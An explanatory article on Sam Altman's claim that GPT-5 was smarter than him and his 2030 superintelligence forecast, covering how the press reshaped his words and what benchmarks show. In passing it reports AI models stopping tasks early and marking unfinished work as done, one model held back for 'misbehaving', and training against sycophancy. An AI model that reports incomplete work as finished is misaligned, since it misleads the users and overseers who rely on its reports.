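# Sam Altman on what AI models can and cannot do: the GPT-5 remark and the 2030 forecast

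## What are GPT-5, AGI and superintelligence?

In June 2026, news reports described Sam Altman, the head of the American company OpenAI, as saying that its AI model GPT-5 was already smarter than he was, that AI still lacked the all-round reasoning needed to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that AI would surpass humans by 2030. Altman made the remarks about GPT-5 and 2030 nine months earlier, in an interview in Berlin with the German news organisation WELT. The phrase about all-round reasoning comes from a news summary of that week in June. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, Quiroz-Gutierrez's article about the interview, ran in Fortune on 26 September 2025 and again on 21 June 2026. By then GPT-5 was ten months old. OpenAI had released five numbered successors and removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT, so Altman's remark was about an older model than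 those in use that June.

Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and is its chief executive. The company's best-known product is ChatGPT, a chatbot launched in late 2022. It also makes Codex, a tool for programmers, and sells other businesses access to the underlying models. On its launch page of 7 August, *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025), OpenAI called GPT-5 its "smartest, fastest, most useful model yet". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5, a new flagship AI model* (2025) quotes Altman calling it "a significant step along our path to AGI". He was not claiming that GPT-5 was already AGI, and he was describing a product his company sells.

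### How OpenAI makes a model

GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", a type of large language model. Such a model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text. The procedure gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the procedure again.

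Pre-training sets the model's parameters. The training program runs through text and, at each point, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. It is zero if the model was certain and right, and grows as *p* falls. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. After trillions of tokens, the parameters encode a good deal of grammar, fact and method, because all of it helps with prediction. OpenAI lists three sources of data in its GPT-5 system card, the document that describes a model's training and safety tests: public material from the internet, material from partner organisations, and text supplied by users or the company's own trainers and researchers.

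The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, something scores each attempt, and the training program makes the kind of attempt that scored well more probable. This method is best suited to tasks with checkable answers, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a program that has to pass a set of tests, because a computer can mark millions of attempts without help. OpenAI uses it to get its "reasoning" models to write out a long stretch of working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The score can also measure qualities other than correctness. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the GPT-5 system card in which OpenAI explains that it scored answers for sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement, and used the score as a reward signal. Still, reinforcement learning is much easier to apply where a machine can do the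 marking, which is part of the usual explanation for why models have improved faster in mathematics and coding than in work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

The training method has not changed much in outline since GPT-5, and OpenAI describes the training of GPT-5.5 in nearly the same words. But Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the company built GPT-6 Astra with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 graphics processors, and for the first time gave other models a significant part in supervising the process.

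After training, the model's parameters stay fixed, so conversations do not change them. Beyond what it learned in training, the model can use only what is in its context window, the text and other input it can process at one time. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model as of December 2026, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens and a knowledge cutoff of 18 May 2026, six months before the model's release. Information about later events has to come from a web search or the user.

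9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature in Codex that lets the model keep notes when the context window fills up and search what came before. The notes are stored as text and don't change the model's parameters. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for a model that keeps acquiring lasting knowledge and skill while in use, which a long memory for text doesn't provide. OpenAI makes lasting changes to these models by training a new version and swapping it in, sometimes under the old name. In October 2025, for example, it updated the quick version of GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress.

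GPT-5 was a system of several models. A router sent each request either to a fast model (Instant) or to a slower reasoning model (Thinking), and subscribers on more expensive plans could also choose a version that took even longer. How capable GPT-5 seemed depended partly on which model answered.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

The models that count as "current" have changed every couple of months since the Berlin interview. Many of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and the dates for October and November 2026 come from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a running copy of those notes.

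| Model | Release | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Newest model at the time of the Berlin interview |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | |
| GPT-5.3 | 5 February 2026 (Codex), 3 March 2026 (Instant) | GPT-5 left ChatGPT on 13 February |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | Million-token context window, built-in computer use |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Newest model when Fortune reran its article |
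| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | In ChatGPT from 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Selected organisations first |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | Newest models as of December 2026 |

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began to label the sizes of a model separately. Sol was then the most capable, Terra was in the middle, and Luna was the cheapest. In September OpenAI added a new top tier, Astra, so "Sol" meant its best model in July and its second best by the autumn. However, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* puts that model close to GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. There is no GPT-6.1 Astra to compare it with. According to Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, OpenAI had sent that model "back to the bench for misbehaving".

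Release dates are also only a rough guide to what exists, because OpenAI may have had a better model than the one the public could test in any given month. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra both went to a small group of organisations before ordinary subscribers had them. Altman had already said in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, that OpenAI had built models more advanced than GPT-5 but could not offer them to the public because it lacked the computing infrastructure.

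### Benchmarks, agents and uneven capability

Most claims about how good these models are rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with each other or with humans. Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, consists of 89 complex programming tasks. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5*, gives scores of 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88% for Claude Mythos 5, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The difference is less than one task. Sol scored 91.9% with a setting that runs several copies of the model in parallel, so a score applies only to a model in a particular set-up, and two set-ups of one model can differ by more than two models do.

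Scores on different versions of a benchmark can't be compared either. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has different tasks from earlier versions, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 57.9% on it (InfoQ, 2026) does not mean that OpenAI's programming models got worse over the summer. A benchmark also becomes less useful for comparing models as scores approach 100%. On the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI reported 35.4% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and 98% for GPT-6 Astra in September, which leaves the next model almost no room to improve.

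An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps with tools, such as a browser or a code editor. The model outputs an instruction, such as opening a page or running a file. Ordinary software executes the instruction and adds the result to the context window, and the model produces its next instruction from the longer text. This repeats until the model outputs that the task is done. In a demonstration that Axios describes, GPT-6 Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also running other errands, such as booking a tennis court. Mistakes can do more harm than in a chat because an agent can delete a file or spend money. OpenAI added rules about this risk to its published guidelines in September 2025, the month of the Berlin interview. Under these rules, an agent should keep to a scope that the user has agreed to and should prefer reversible actions.

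Uneven capability, which researchers often call jaggedness, means that a model beats experts at some tasks but fails at others that most people find easy. It is easiest to see in long tasks of this kind. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports impressive benchmark results for the two models, but also complaints from early testers who had seen them get stuck in unproductive loops or finish a task prematurely. OpenAI thought that some of the testers had missed last-minute improvements, but it conceded that the experience of using the models could be better. Similarly, a system that can build a 3D game may sort half a box of receipts and mark the job as finished, though even a person sorting receipts for the first time can see whether the box is empty.

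### AGI and superintelligence

People in the field use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in many senses. OpenAI's official definition, from its April 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the charter makes it the company's mission to ensure that such systems benefit all of humanity. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described this as wanting to make machines smarter than people, but the definition is more specific. It compares systems with humans on work that somebody would pay for, so it does not require consciousness or understanding, and it requires reasoning only as far as the work does. It also excludes a system that performs brilliantly but needs a person to steer every step, because such a system is not highly autonomous.

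"Most" could refer to most kinds of task or to most of the money that people earn by doing them, and the two could give different answers. It is also unclear whether physical labour counts, which makes a large difference for a system that runs on a server, and whether the humans to outperform are average workers or the best in each trade. The charter contains no test for AGI and no provision for who decides whether a system qualifies. The answer matters because OpenAI commits in the charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-minded rival that comes close to AGI first. The typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

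The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed the effect of this looseness. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI presented the model as the likely onset of AGI, and cites the charter's wording alongside that claim. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as there was no agreed test. OpenAI had meanwhile moved somewhat away from the term. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) finds less emphasis on AGI in the principles Altman published in April than in the charter, and Altman's own use of the word has also shifted over the years. The charter's sentence is still the most precise definition OpenAI has endorsed, so from here on "AGI" has that meaning unless otherwise noted.

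Superintelligence is AI well beyond human ability. Altman gave a more concrete marker in the Berlin interview, saying that scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" would "start to feel like" something that deserved the name.

The definitions do not require AGI to come before superintelligence. AGI in the charter's sense depends on how much of the world's paid work a system can take over, whereas Altman's threshold for superintelligence is a level of ability that a system might reach in a single science. A model that proved theorems beyond any living mathematician but could not keep track of a week's office work would have moved some way towards superintelligence without being AGI. A system that did most jobs slightly better than the people now doing them would be AGI but might never discover anything. AGI would be certain to come first only if capability grew evenly across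 tasks, and so far it has grown unevenly.

The word "cannot" makes Altman's mark hard to verify, because nobody can show that human scientists would never have found a given result. At most, one can show that they had looked for it, perhaps for decades, and that a machine found it first.

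## What did Altman say, and when?

Altman gave the interview on Thursday 25 September 2025, the day after the media group Axel Springer presented him with its annual award at its Berlin headquarters. Axel Springer owns WELT, POLITICO and Business Insider. The interviewer was Jan Philipp Burgard, editor-in-chief of Die Welt, according to midian182's TechSpot article *Sam Altman predicts Artificial General Intelligence by 2030*. Burgard interviewed Altman for the Axel Springer Global Reporters Network, which includes several of the group's titles.

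Two remarks in the conversation show that it took place on 25 September. Altman mentions an announcement "yesterday" with SAP and Microsoft about AI services for the German public sector, and OpenAI (2025) dated that announcement 24 September. Burgard mentions that Altman had met the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, the day before. osna.fm's *Sam Altman Meets German Government Five Times Amid Digital Sovereignty Concerns*, which draws on a ministry's answer to members of parliament, also dates that meeting to 24 September. It adds that Altman talked to the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, on the 25th, so he was presumably still in Berlin.

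The setting was friendly to Altman. Axel Springer had just honoured him for entrepreneurial boldness and the responsible use of AI, and its advertising arm had scheduled a WELT summit on AI for about 130 guests in the same building over the same two days (Media Impact, 2025). Fortune reported in December 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Axel Springer for using its content to train AI models. Burgard did ask some hard questions, such as whether OpenAI had neglected safety on its way to becoming a commercial company. But on the forecasts he pressed only for a date, and didn't ask what "smarter" meant or what would count as the forecast turning out wrong.

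### Altman's answers in order

Burgard spoke German and Altman answered in English. Less than a minute into the broadcast, Burgard asked when exactly there would be a superintelligence smarter than humans "in allen Eigenschaften" (in all respects).

Altman began by saying that "in many ways GPT-5 is already smarter than me at least", and probably smarter than a lot of other people. He said it could do things that many people would struggle with, but was also "not able to do a lot of things that humans could do easily". He expected this to continue "for a while", with AI systems doing some things incredibly well and struggling with others, and the people using them supplying the insight, creativity and ingenuity.

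Altman said that progress had been very fast in the almost three years since ChatGPT launched, and that he expected it to stay "extremely steep". He said it would become "very plausible" in "another couple of years" for AI to make scientific discoveries that humans could not make alone, which was his threshold for superintelligence. Two years from the interview is about September 2027.

Burgard asked again, this time for the year in which Altman expected "this superintelligence". Altman replied that he had learned how hard it was to be precise, even when the direction was clear. But he said he would be very surprised if there were no models by 2030 that were "extraordinarily capable" and could "do things that we ourselves cannot do". He would also be surprised if progress in 2026 were slower than in 2024 and 2025, so he expected models by the end of 2026 that would have seemed "quite surprising"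 in September 2025.

Altman's 2030 forecast is more ambiguous than the headlines suggest. Before Burgard asked about "this superintelligence", he had described it as smarter than humans in all respects, while Altman had described it as making discoveries that humans can't. Altman's reply doesn't quite match either description. Models that do things we cannot do only have to beat people at something, and chess programs did that decades ago. "Extraordinarily capable" presumably raises the bar, but he did not say how far. The most natural reading is that he was giving an outer limit for the scientific discoveries he had just described, not for a machine that is better than people at everything. On that reading, he expected such discoveries to become plausible around 2027 and would be very surprised if they had not come by 2030.

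Burgard next asked what percentage of today's jobs would disappear in the foreseeable future, and Altman did not give one. He said jobs turn over anyway, citing a statistic he remembered that half of them change about every 75 years. He expected AI to speed this up, and many existing jobs to go away entirely. But he found it more useful to think about tasks, and he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30 to 40% of the tasks in today's economy "in the not very distant future". If AI took over four of an accountant's ten tasks, it would be doing 40% of them, but the accountant might still have a job. Altman also gave no year for the figure, and saying he could easily imagine it is weaker than saying he expected it.

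Altman did not use the term AGI in any of these answers. It came up a few minutes later, when Burgard quoted the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has compared a superintelligence's relation to humans with that of humans to ants. Altman recalled that his co-founder Ilya Sutskever had hoped AGI would treat humanity like a loving parent. Altman called this a beautiful way to put it, but said that such questions anthropomorphise AGI, which he believed would be an enormously capable tool. He did not say when AGI would arrive or what current models would need to reach it.

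### The recording and the printed text

Two copies of the broadcast are on the video site Dailymotion, each with a transcript made by speech recognition software. In one transcript, Altman's answer about the year mentions the end of the decade and includes the words "by 2030", at two minutes and eleven seconds. The other transcript leaves this out and starts the sentence with "If we don't have models". Since both come from the same recording, the software missed those words in the second transcript, and Altman did say "by 2030".

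The printed text supports this. POLITICO Magazine's English version, which a blogger has reposted as *When Sam Altman Predicts a ‘Superintelligence’ Might Arrive*, has the date in the same place. POLITICO's introduction describes Altman as wary of making predictions, but willing to engage with the question if "prodded long enough". That fits the recording, in which he named 2030 only when Burgard asked a second time.

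POLITICO edited the conversation for length and clarity, according to a note above the text. Most of the cuts are harmless, such as the occasional "you know", but POLITICO also removed Altman's entire forecast for the end of 2026. It was the dated statement in the interview that readers could check soonest.

The transcripts have a larger gap near the beginning, from the fifth to the thirtieth second, so most of Altman's first answer is missing. The software also garbled the question, which seems to have been about human qualities that AI will never have. Fortune quotes a few sentences that evidently belong to this answer. In them Altman says that "these qualities" will matter more and more, because people with an incredible tool at their disposal still have to work out what to do and what others will find useful. He was talking about the role that would remain for people, and in the quoted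 sentences he doesn't mention any weakness in the models' reasoning.

### How the remarks changed in the retelling

News reports began changing Altman's wording almost at once. Oneindia's *Sam Altman Warns AI Could Replace 40% of Jobs* quoted him as calling GPT-5 "already smarter than me and many others", omitting "in many ways". Both that article and Nigam's *AI could replace 40 per cent of jobs* changed tasks to jobs, and Nigam added that it could happen within a few years. TechSpot's article kept "in many ways", but its headline announced AGI by 2030, and its first sentence explained AGI as an AI vastly smarter than humans, which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence. The article, by midian182, also presented Sutskever's hope about the loving parent as Altman's own opinion.

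The June 2026 reports come from Fortune's article and its update. In the week of the update, the Indian news site NewsBytes published the summary with the phrase about all-round reasoning. The table traces three statements from the interview to that summary.

| Version | GPT-5 | What AI cannot do | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview, 25 September 2025 | "In many ways" smarter than Altman | "A lot of things" that are easy for humans | Altman very surprised if no models "do things that we ourselves cannot do" |
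| Fortune, 26 September 2025 | "Already smarter than he is" | "Some things" that are easy for humans | Nearly the same quotation, under the headline that AI will surpass human intelligence |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez, updated version, 21 June 2026 | Only in the page's description for search engines | As in 2025 | As in 2025 |
| NewsBytes, same week | Already smarter than he is | Lacks the "all-around reasoning needed for true AGI" | AI surpasses humans in almost everything |

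Fortune's first version reordered Altman's answer and weakened its caveat. In the interview, Altman began with GPT-5 and described its intelligence and its failures together. Fortune opened with 2030 and then had Altman "add" that the newest model was already smarter than he was, which made GPT-5 look like the first part of the forecast to come true. Altman had said that GPT-5 was not able to do a lot of things that humans find easy, but the article said that AI "may still not be able to do some things". It also left out his expectation that this would last for a while.

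Fortune's version of the 2026 forecast is less precise than Altman's. Altman expected surprising models by the end of the year. Fortune wrote that models developed "as soon as 2026" could be surprising, which makes the surprise only a possibility and gives an earliest date instead of a deadline. Some of this change may have happened before the text reached Fortune, because the word "interview" in the June version links to a Business Insider article, not to WELT.

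The first version is no longer easy to find. Its old web address now shows Quiroz-Gutierrez's text, dated June 2026, so links from September 2025 open the later article. A copy of the original remains on another part of Fortune's website, and Fortune China (2025) reprinted the English text that November, including the sentence about the model that was smarter than Altman.

Quiroz-Gutierrez's main cut in the updated article is the claim in that sentence. GPT-5 had long been superseded by then. But the description that search engines and social networks can show beneath the headline still reads "The OpenAI CEO said GPT-5 is already smarter than he is." Someone who saw only a preview in June 2026 could therefore read about a remark that was no longer in the article.

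Fortune made some effort to mark the material as old. The new version places the interview "in late 2025", changes "as soon as 2026" to "as soon as this year", and ends with the original publication date. But Fortune left other passages unchanged. The article still says Altman commented at the data centre in Abilene, Texas, "this week", although the event was in September 2025. It also still says OpenAI cannot release models more advanced than GPT-5, although by then anyone with a ChatGPT account could use one. And because the new version is dated June 2026, a hasty reader will take Altman's "another couple of years" to mean mid-2028, nine months later than he forecast.

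According to the headline of both versions of the Fortune article, other AI billionaires expect AI to surpass humans even sooner than Altman does. The 2025 version cited two of them: Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who thought that AI would surpass the smartest human by 2026. The update replaced Musk's forecast with his remark that money will one day stop being relevant, so Amodei is now the only rival with an earlier date. Fortune puts that date slightly too early. It has him expecting AI to beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027, but the address of the Ars Technica article it links to has "shortly after 2027".

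Other sites mistook the update for news. On 22 June, one day after the update, the AI site Creati.ai published *The Road to Superintelligence* (2026), which attributes the 2030 projection to "a recent discourse" by Altman. The forecast therefore circulated again as if he had just made it, with no mention of the model he had been discussing in Berlin.

### Where "all-around reasoning" came from

NewsBytes went further than Fortune in two places. The first is the claim that AI will surpass humans in almost everything by 2030. Altman said nothing so broad in Berlin. Fortune's article does include the phrase, two paragraphs below the passage on what AI still can't do, but attributes it to Amodei, with a date of 2027. The most likely explanation is that Amodei's wording was combined with Altman's date.

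The second is the statement that AI still lacks the "all-around reasoning needed for true AGI". It has no equivalent in POLITICO's text, in either transcript of the broadcast or in either version of Fortune's article. The closest match is the remark about tasks that humans find easy, which might become a lack of all-around ability in a very short summary. But Altman said only that GPT-5 succeeded at some things and failed at others. The summary attributes the failures to a lack of reasoning and presents that as the obstacle to AGI. In the interview, Altman gave no cause and did not mention a threshold.

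Elsewhere in the conversation, Burgard suggested that an AI might one day govern in place of an American president. Altman replied that he didn't think people wanted that anytime soon, and that they would still want a human to sign off on decisions. Asked how his son should prepare for the job market, Altman recommended learning how to learn, and said he was confident that people would remain "the center of the story for each other". In both answers he based the human role on what people want and care about, and did not say that a machine would be unable to reason well enough.

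Altman may have said something similar on another occasion in June 2026, which NewsBytes then combined with the Fortune article, but no such remark has come to light. His next known comments on the subject suggest the opposite view. On the podcast *Invest Like the Best* in July, according to a Chinese report by Long Yue (龙玥), *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he said that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had just released, was already near the threshold. Unless an earlier source turns up, the phrase about all-around reasoning is best treated as NewsBytes's wording, not Altman's.

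## In what sense was GPT-5 smarter than a person?

Altman compared himself with GPT-5 months before OpenAI released it. He was on a panel called "The Age of AI" at the Technical University of Berlin on 7 February 2025 (the date comes from a PinkNews photo caption). According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman doubts he'll be smarter than GPT-5*, he asked who in the audience felt smarter than GPT-4, and several people raised their hands. He then asked who thought they would still be smarter than GPT-5, and fewer did. Altman said he didn't expect to be. Beebom's *Sam Altman* quotes him as adding that he wasn't sad about it, because people would be able to do incredible things with the model, and researchers would be able to do things they couldn't before.

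By July Altman had an example. Business Today's *Sam Altman says AI might one day solve questions* (2025) reports that he said on the comedian Theo Von's podcast that he had put a question he didn't understand into GPT-5, which "answered it perfectly". According to Storyboard18, the question had come in an email, and Altman felt "useless relative to the AI" at something he thought he should have been able to do. The example involves only one question, and Altman was judging the answer without having understood the question himself.

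Altman was more precise in a conversation with the video journalist Cleo Abram, published on 8 August, the day after the launch. In the transcript, The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next* (2025), he called the model "quite remarkable in many ways, quite limited in others". He was amazed that one piece of software could do tasks from any field that would take an expert three minutes, five minutes or an hour. He thought AI was already superhuman at one-minute tasks but had a long way to go on tasks that take a thousand hours, which he called "a real weak point". He pointed out that GPT-4 had passed all sorts of exams while clearly lacking much of what humans are good at.

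Altman seems to have used "smarter" to mean that GPT-5 could answer hard, short questions faster and in more fields than any one person could. People can test that claim, and several groups tested GPT-5 in 2025.

### Competition mathematics and quick programs

Altman told Abram that OpenAI had recently reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest of the school competitions. Contestants have nine hours for six problems, an average of an hour and a half each. He said many professional mathematicians wouldn't solve a single one, though some of the human medallists had scored higher than OpenAI. A year earlier, the company's models could only do well on problems that take a professional a few seconds to a few minutes.

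The medal is weak evidence about GPT-5, though, because Altman said "we" had scored at the top level and did not credit GPT-5. Unlike a research problem, an olympiad problem is also guaranteed to have a fairly short solution. Altman estimated that a significant new theorem might take one of the world's best mathematicians a thousand hours.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) gave GPT-5 full marks in arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, where GPT-4 had earned four points out of ten. In one sample question, three whole numbers form a geometric sequence with 720 in the middle, and the task is to find the digit sum of the smallest possible third number. (The number is 768, so the answer is 21.) Many graduates would need a while to solve it. But the paper's standard is a well-educated adult, so full marks don't show how far beyond that standard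 GPT-5 was. By the end of 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and school competitions no longer separate the best models from the best people.

Altman's favourite example from programming was the game Snake. As a schoolboy he spent a long time writing it for his graphing calculator. An early version of GPT-5 wrote the game in seven seconds, then added new features as fast as he could think of them. But many people have written Snake and published the code, so the example is weak evidence of how well the model would do on an unfamiliar or longer job.

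### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure this. For each of its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, it estimates how long a human expert needs. It then runs the model on every task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time, the curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the model's chance of success and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the model's "50% time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's at about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

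Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so this does not mean that GPT-5 worked for that long. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so it could not do every two-hour task half the time. Its success varied widely even among tasks of similar length within one profession.

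A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that somebody depends on. At 80% reliability, GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. A curve through the 50% and 80% horizons gives GPT-5 about a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 1 to 4.5 hours for the 50% horizon and from 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon.

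METR's human comparison is fair in that it pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, and gives them much the same instructions and tools as the model. But it favors the model because these people start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee or freelancer would. Someone who already knew the project would be quicker, so a "two-hour task" may take much less time for the person who normally does it. The tasks are also self-contained, with a clear test for success. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

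The figure depends heavily on the method. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that enlarging the set of tasks in January 2026 raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which would make it about three and a half hours, although the model had not changed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The rate of growth hardly changed in any version of the analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reports that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

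In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. Its November update added harder and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report from MIT Technology Review, says the best models are still improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful. Real projects may also be harder than the test set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and calculates that at 80% reliability the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as those on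 the companies' own work.

### Professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, tested GPT-5 on a wider range of jobs. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. An expert needs about seven hours for an average task. In the main experiment, which used 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

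Graders rated GPT-5's work better than the human's in 39.0% of cases, which the paper calls its win rate. The best model was Claude Opus 4.1, from the rival company Anthropic. Graders judged its work to be as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of cases. The human standard is much higher than in most tests of AI, so 39% is impressive. Few people could do as well in even three or four of the 44 occupations.

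GPT-5's strength was accuracy. It followed instructions better than the other models and made fewer calculation mistakes than most of them, but it often lost because its documents looked bad. Other experts who reviewed its losing entries most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5. Professional quality is partly a matter of taste, and two human graders agreed only 71% of the time.

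The experiment also shows that GPT-5's speed saves much less time if an expert has to check its work. A professional needed 404 minutes on average to complete a task. GPT-5 was 90 times faster, taking about four and a half minutes, but an expert needed 109 minutes to review its work. If the expert then redid the 61% of tasks that GPT-5 hadn't won, the expected total was 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes per task, which is roughly a tenth less than the professional needed alone.

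GDPval leaves out physical work, tasks that need conversation with colleagues, and most of the effort of finding out what the job is. Each request contained everything the model needed to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. That fits Altman's view that people would still have to supply the insight. The 39% figure dates from 2025, and scores had been rising roughly linearly from one OpenAI model to the next. OpenAI has released nine numbered versions since GPT-5, so the figure is a poor guide to what the company's models can do in December 2026.

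### Puzzles that people can solve

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, designed the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark around problems that are easy for people but hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Specialist knowledge doesn't help. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* says that people spent about 2.3 minutes on a puzzle, while the top AI models scored below 5% in May 2025. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from before GPT-5, scored 3.0%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, which gives 60% as the average for people.

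An ordinary person is good at ARC-AGI-2 but far from perfect. The leaderboard lists humans at 100%, which is misleading. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* explains that this figure means only that at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved at least part of it. On the 120 puzzles that count towards the score, the average participant solved about 53% at most. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) adds that these puzzles are not public, but have passed through AI companies' systems. Some of the puzzles have more than one reasonable answer, so everyone gets two guesses.

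In December 2025, four months after GPT-5, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as the average participant, at a cost of $1.90 per puzzle. Google's Gemini Deep Think has since reached 85%. By the end of 2026, ARC-AGI-2 is no longer an example of something people do better than models, and ARC Prize has a newer test, ARC-AGI-3, to show what people still do better. People did better on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles when Altman gave his February talk, but the gap had mostly closed within a year.

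### A profile of ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human cognitive tests to AI. They used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human mental abilities based on a century of test results. They define AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult across all of these abilities, whereas OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of paid work. Each of ten abilities is worth up to ten points, and a total of 100 would be AGI.

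| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored seven points for reasoning, including full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know. It got half marks for induction, which means finding a rule from examples, as in ARC-AGI-2. It got no marks for adaptation, which is tested with a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer the rule when told only "right" or "wrong". It also got no marks for visual reasoning, such as picking out a rotated shape.

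Each ability was worth at most ten points, so GPT-5 lost points where it fell short of an educated adult but gained no extra points where it was far ahead of one. Its total of 57 therefore doesn't mean that it had 57% of a person's intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested it in automatic mode, in which a router chose the model, so the reasoning model alone might have scored higher.

The equal weights are also open to question. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system unable to retain anything new loses only ten points, though it is doubtful that anyone would call such a system generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) considers it a clear strength of the definition that psychologists fixed the ten abilities in advance, so an AI can't pass by excelling at a convenient few. But it also notes that the definition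 leaves out the ability to act independently.

### Why GPT-5 failed at easy things

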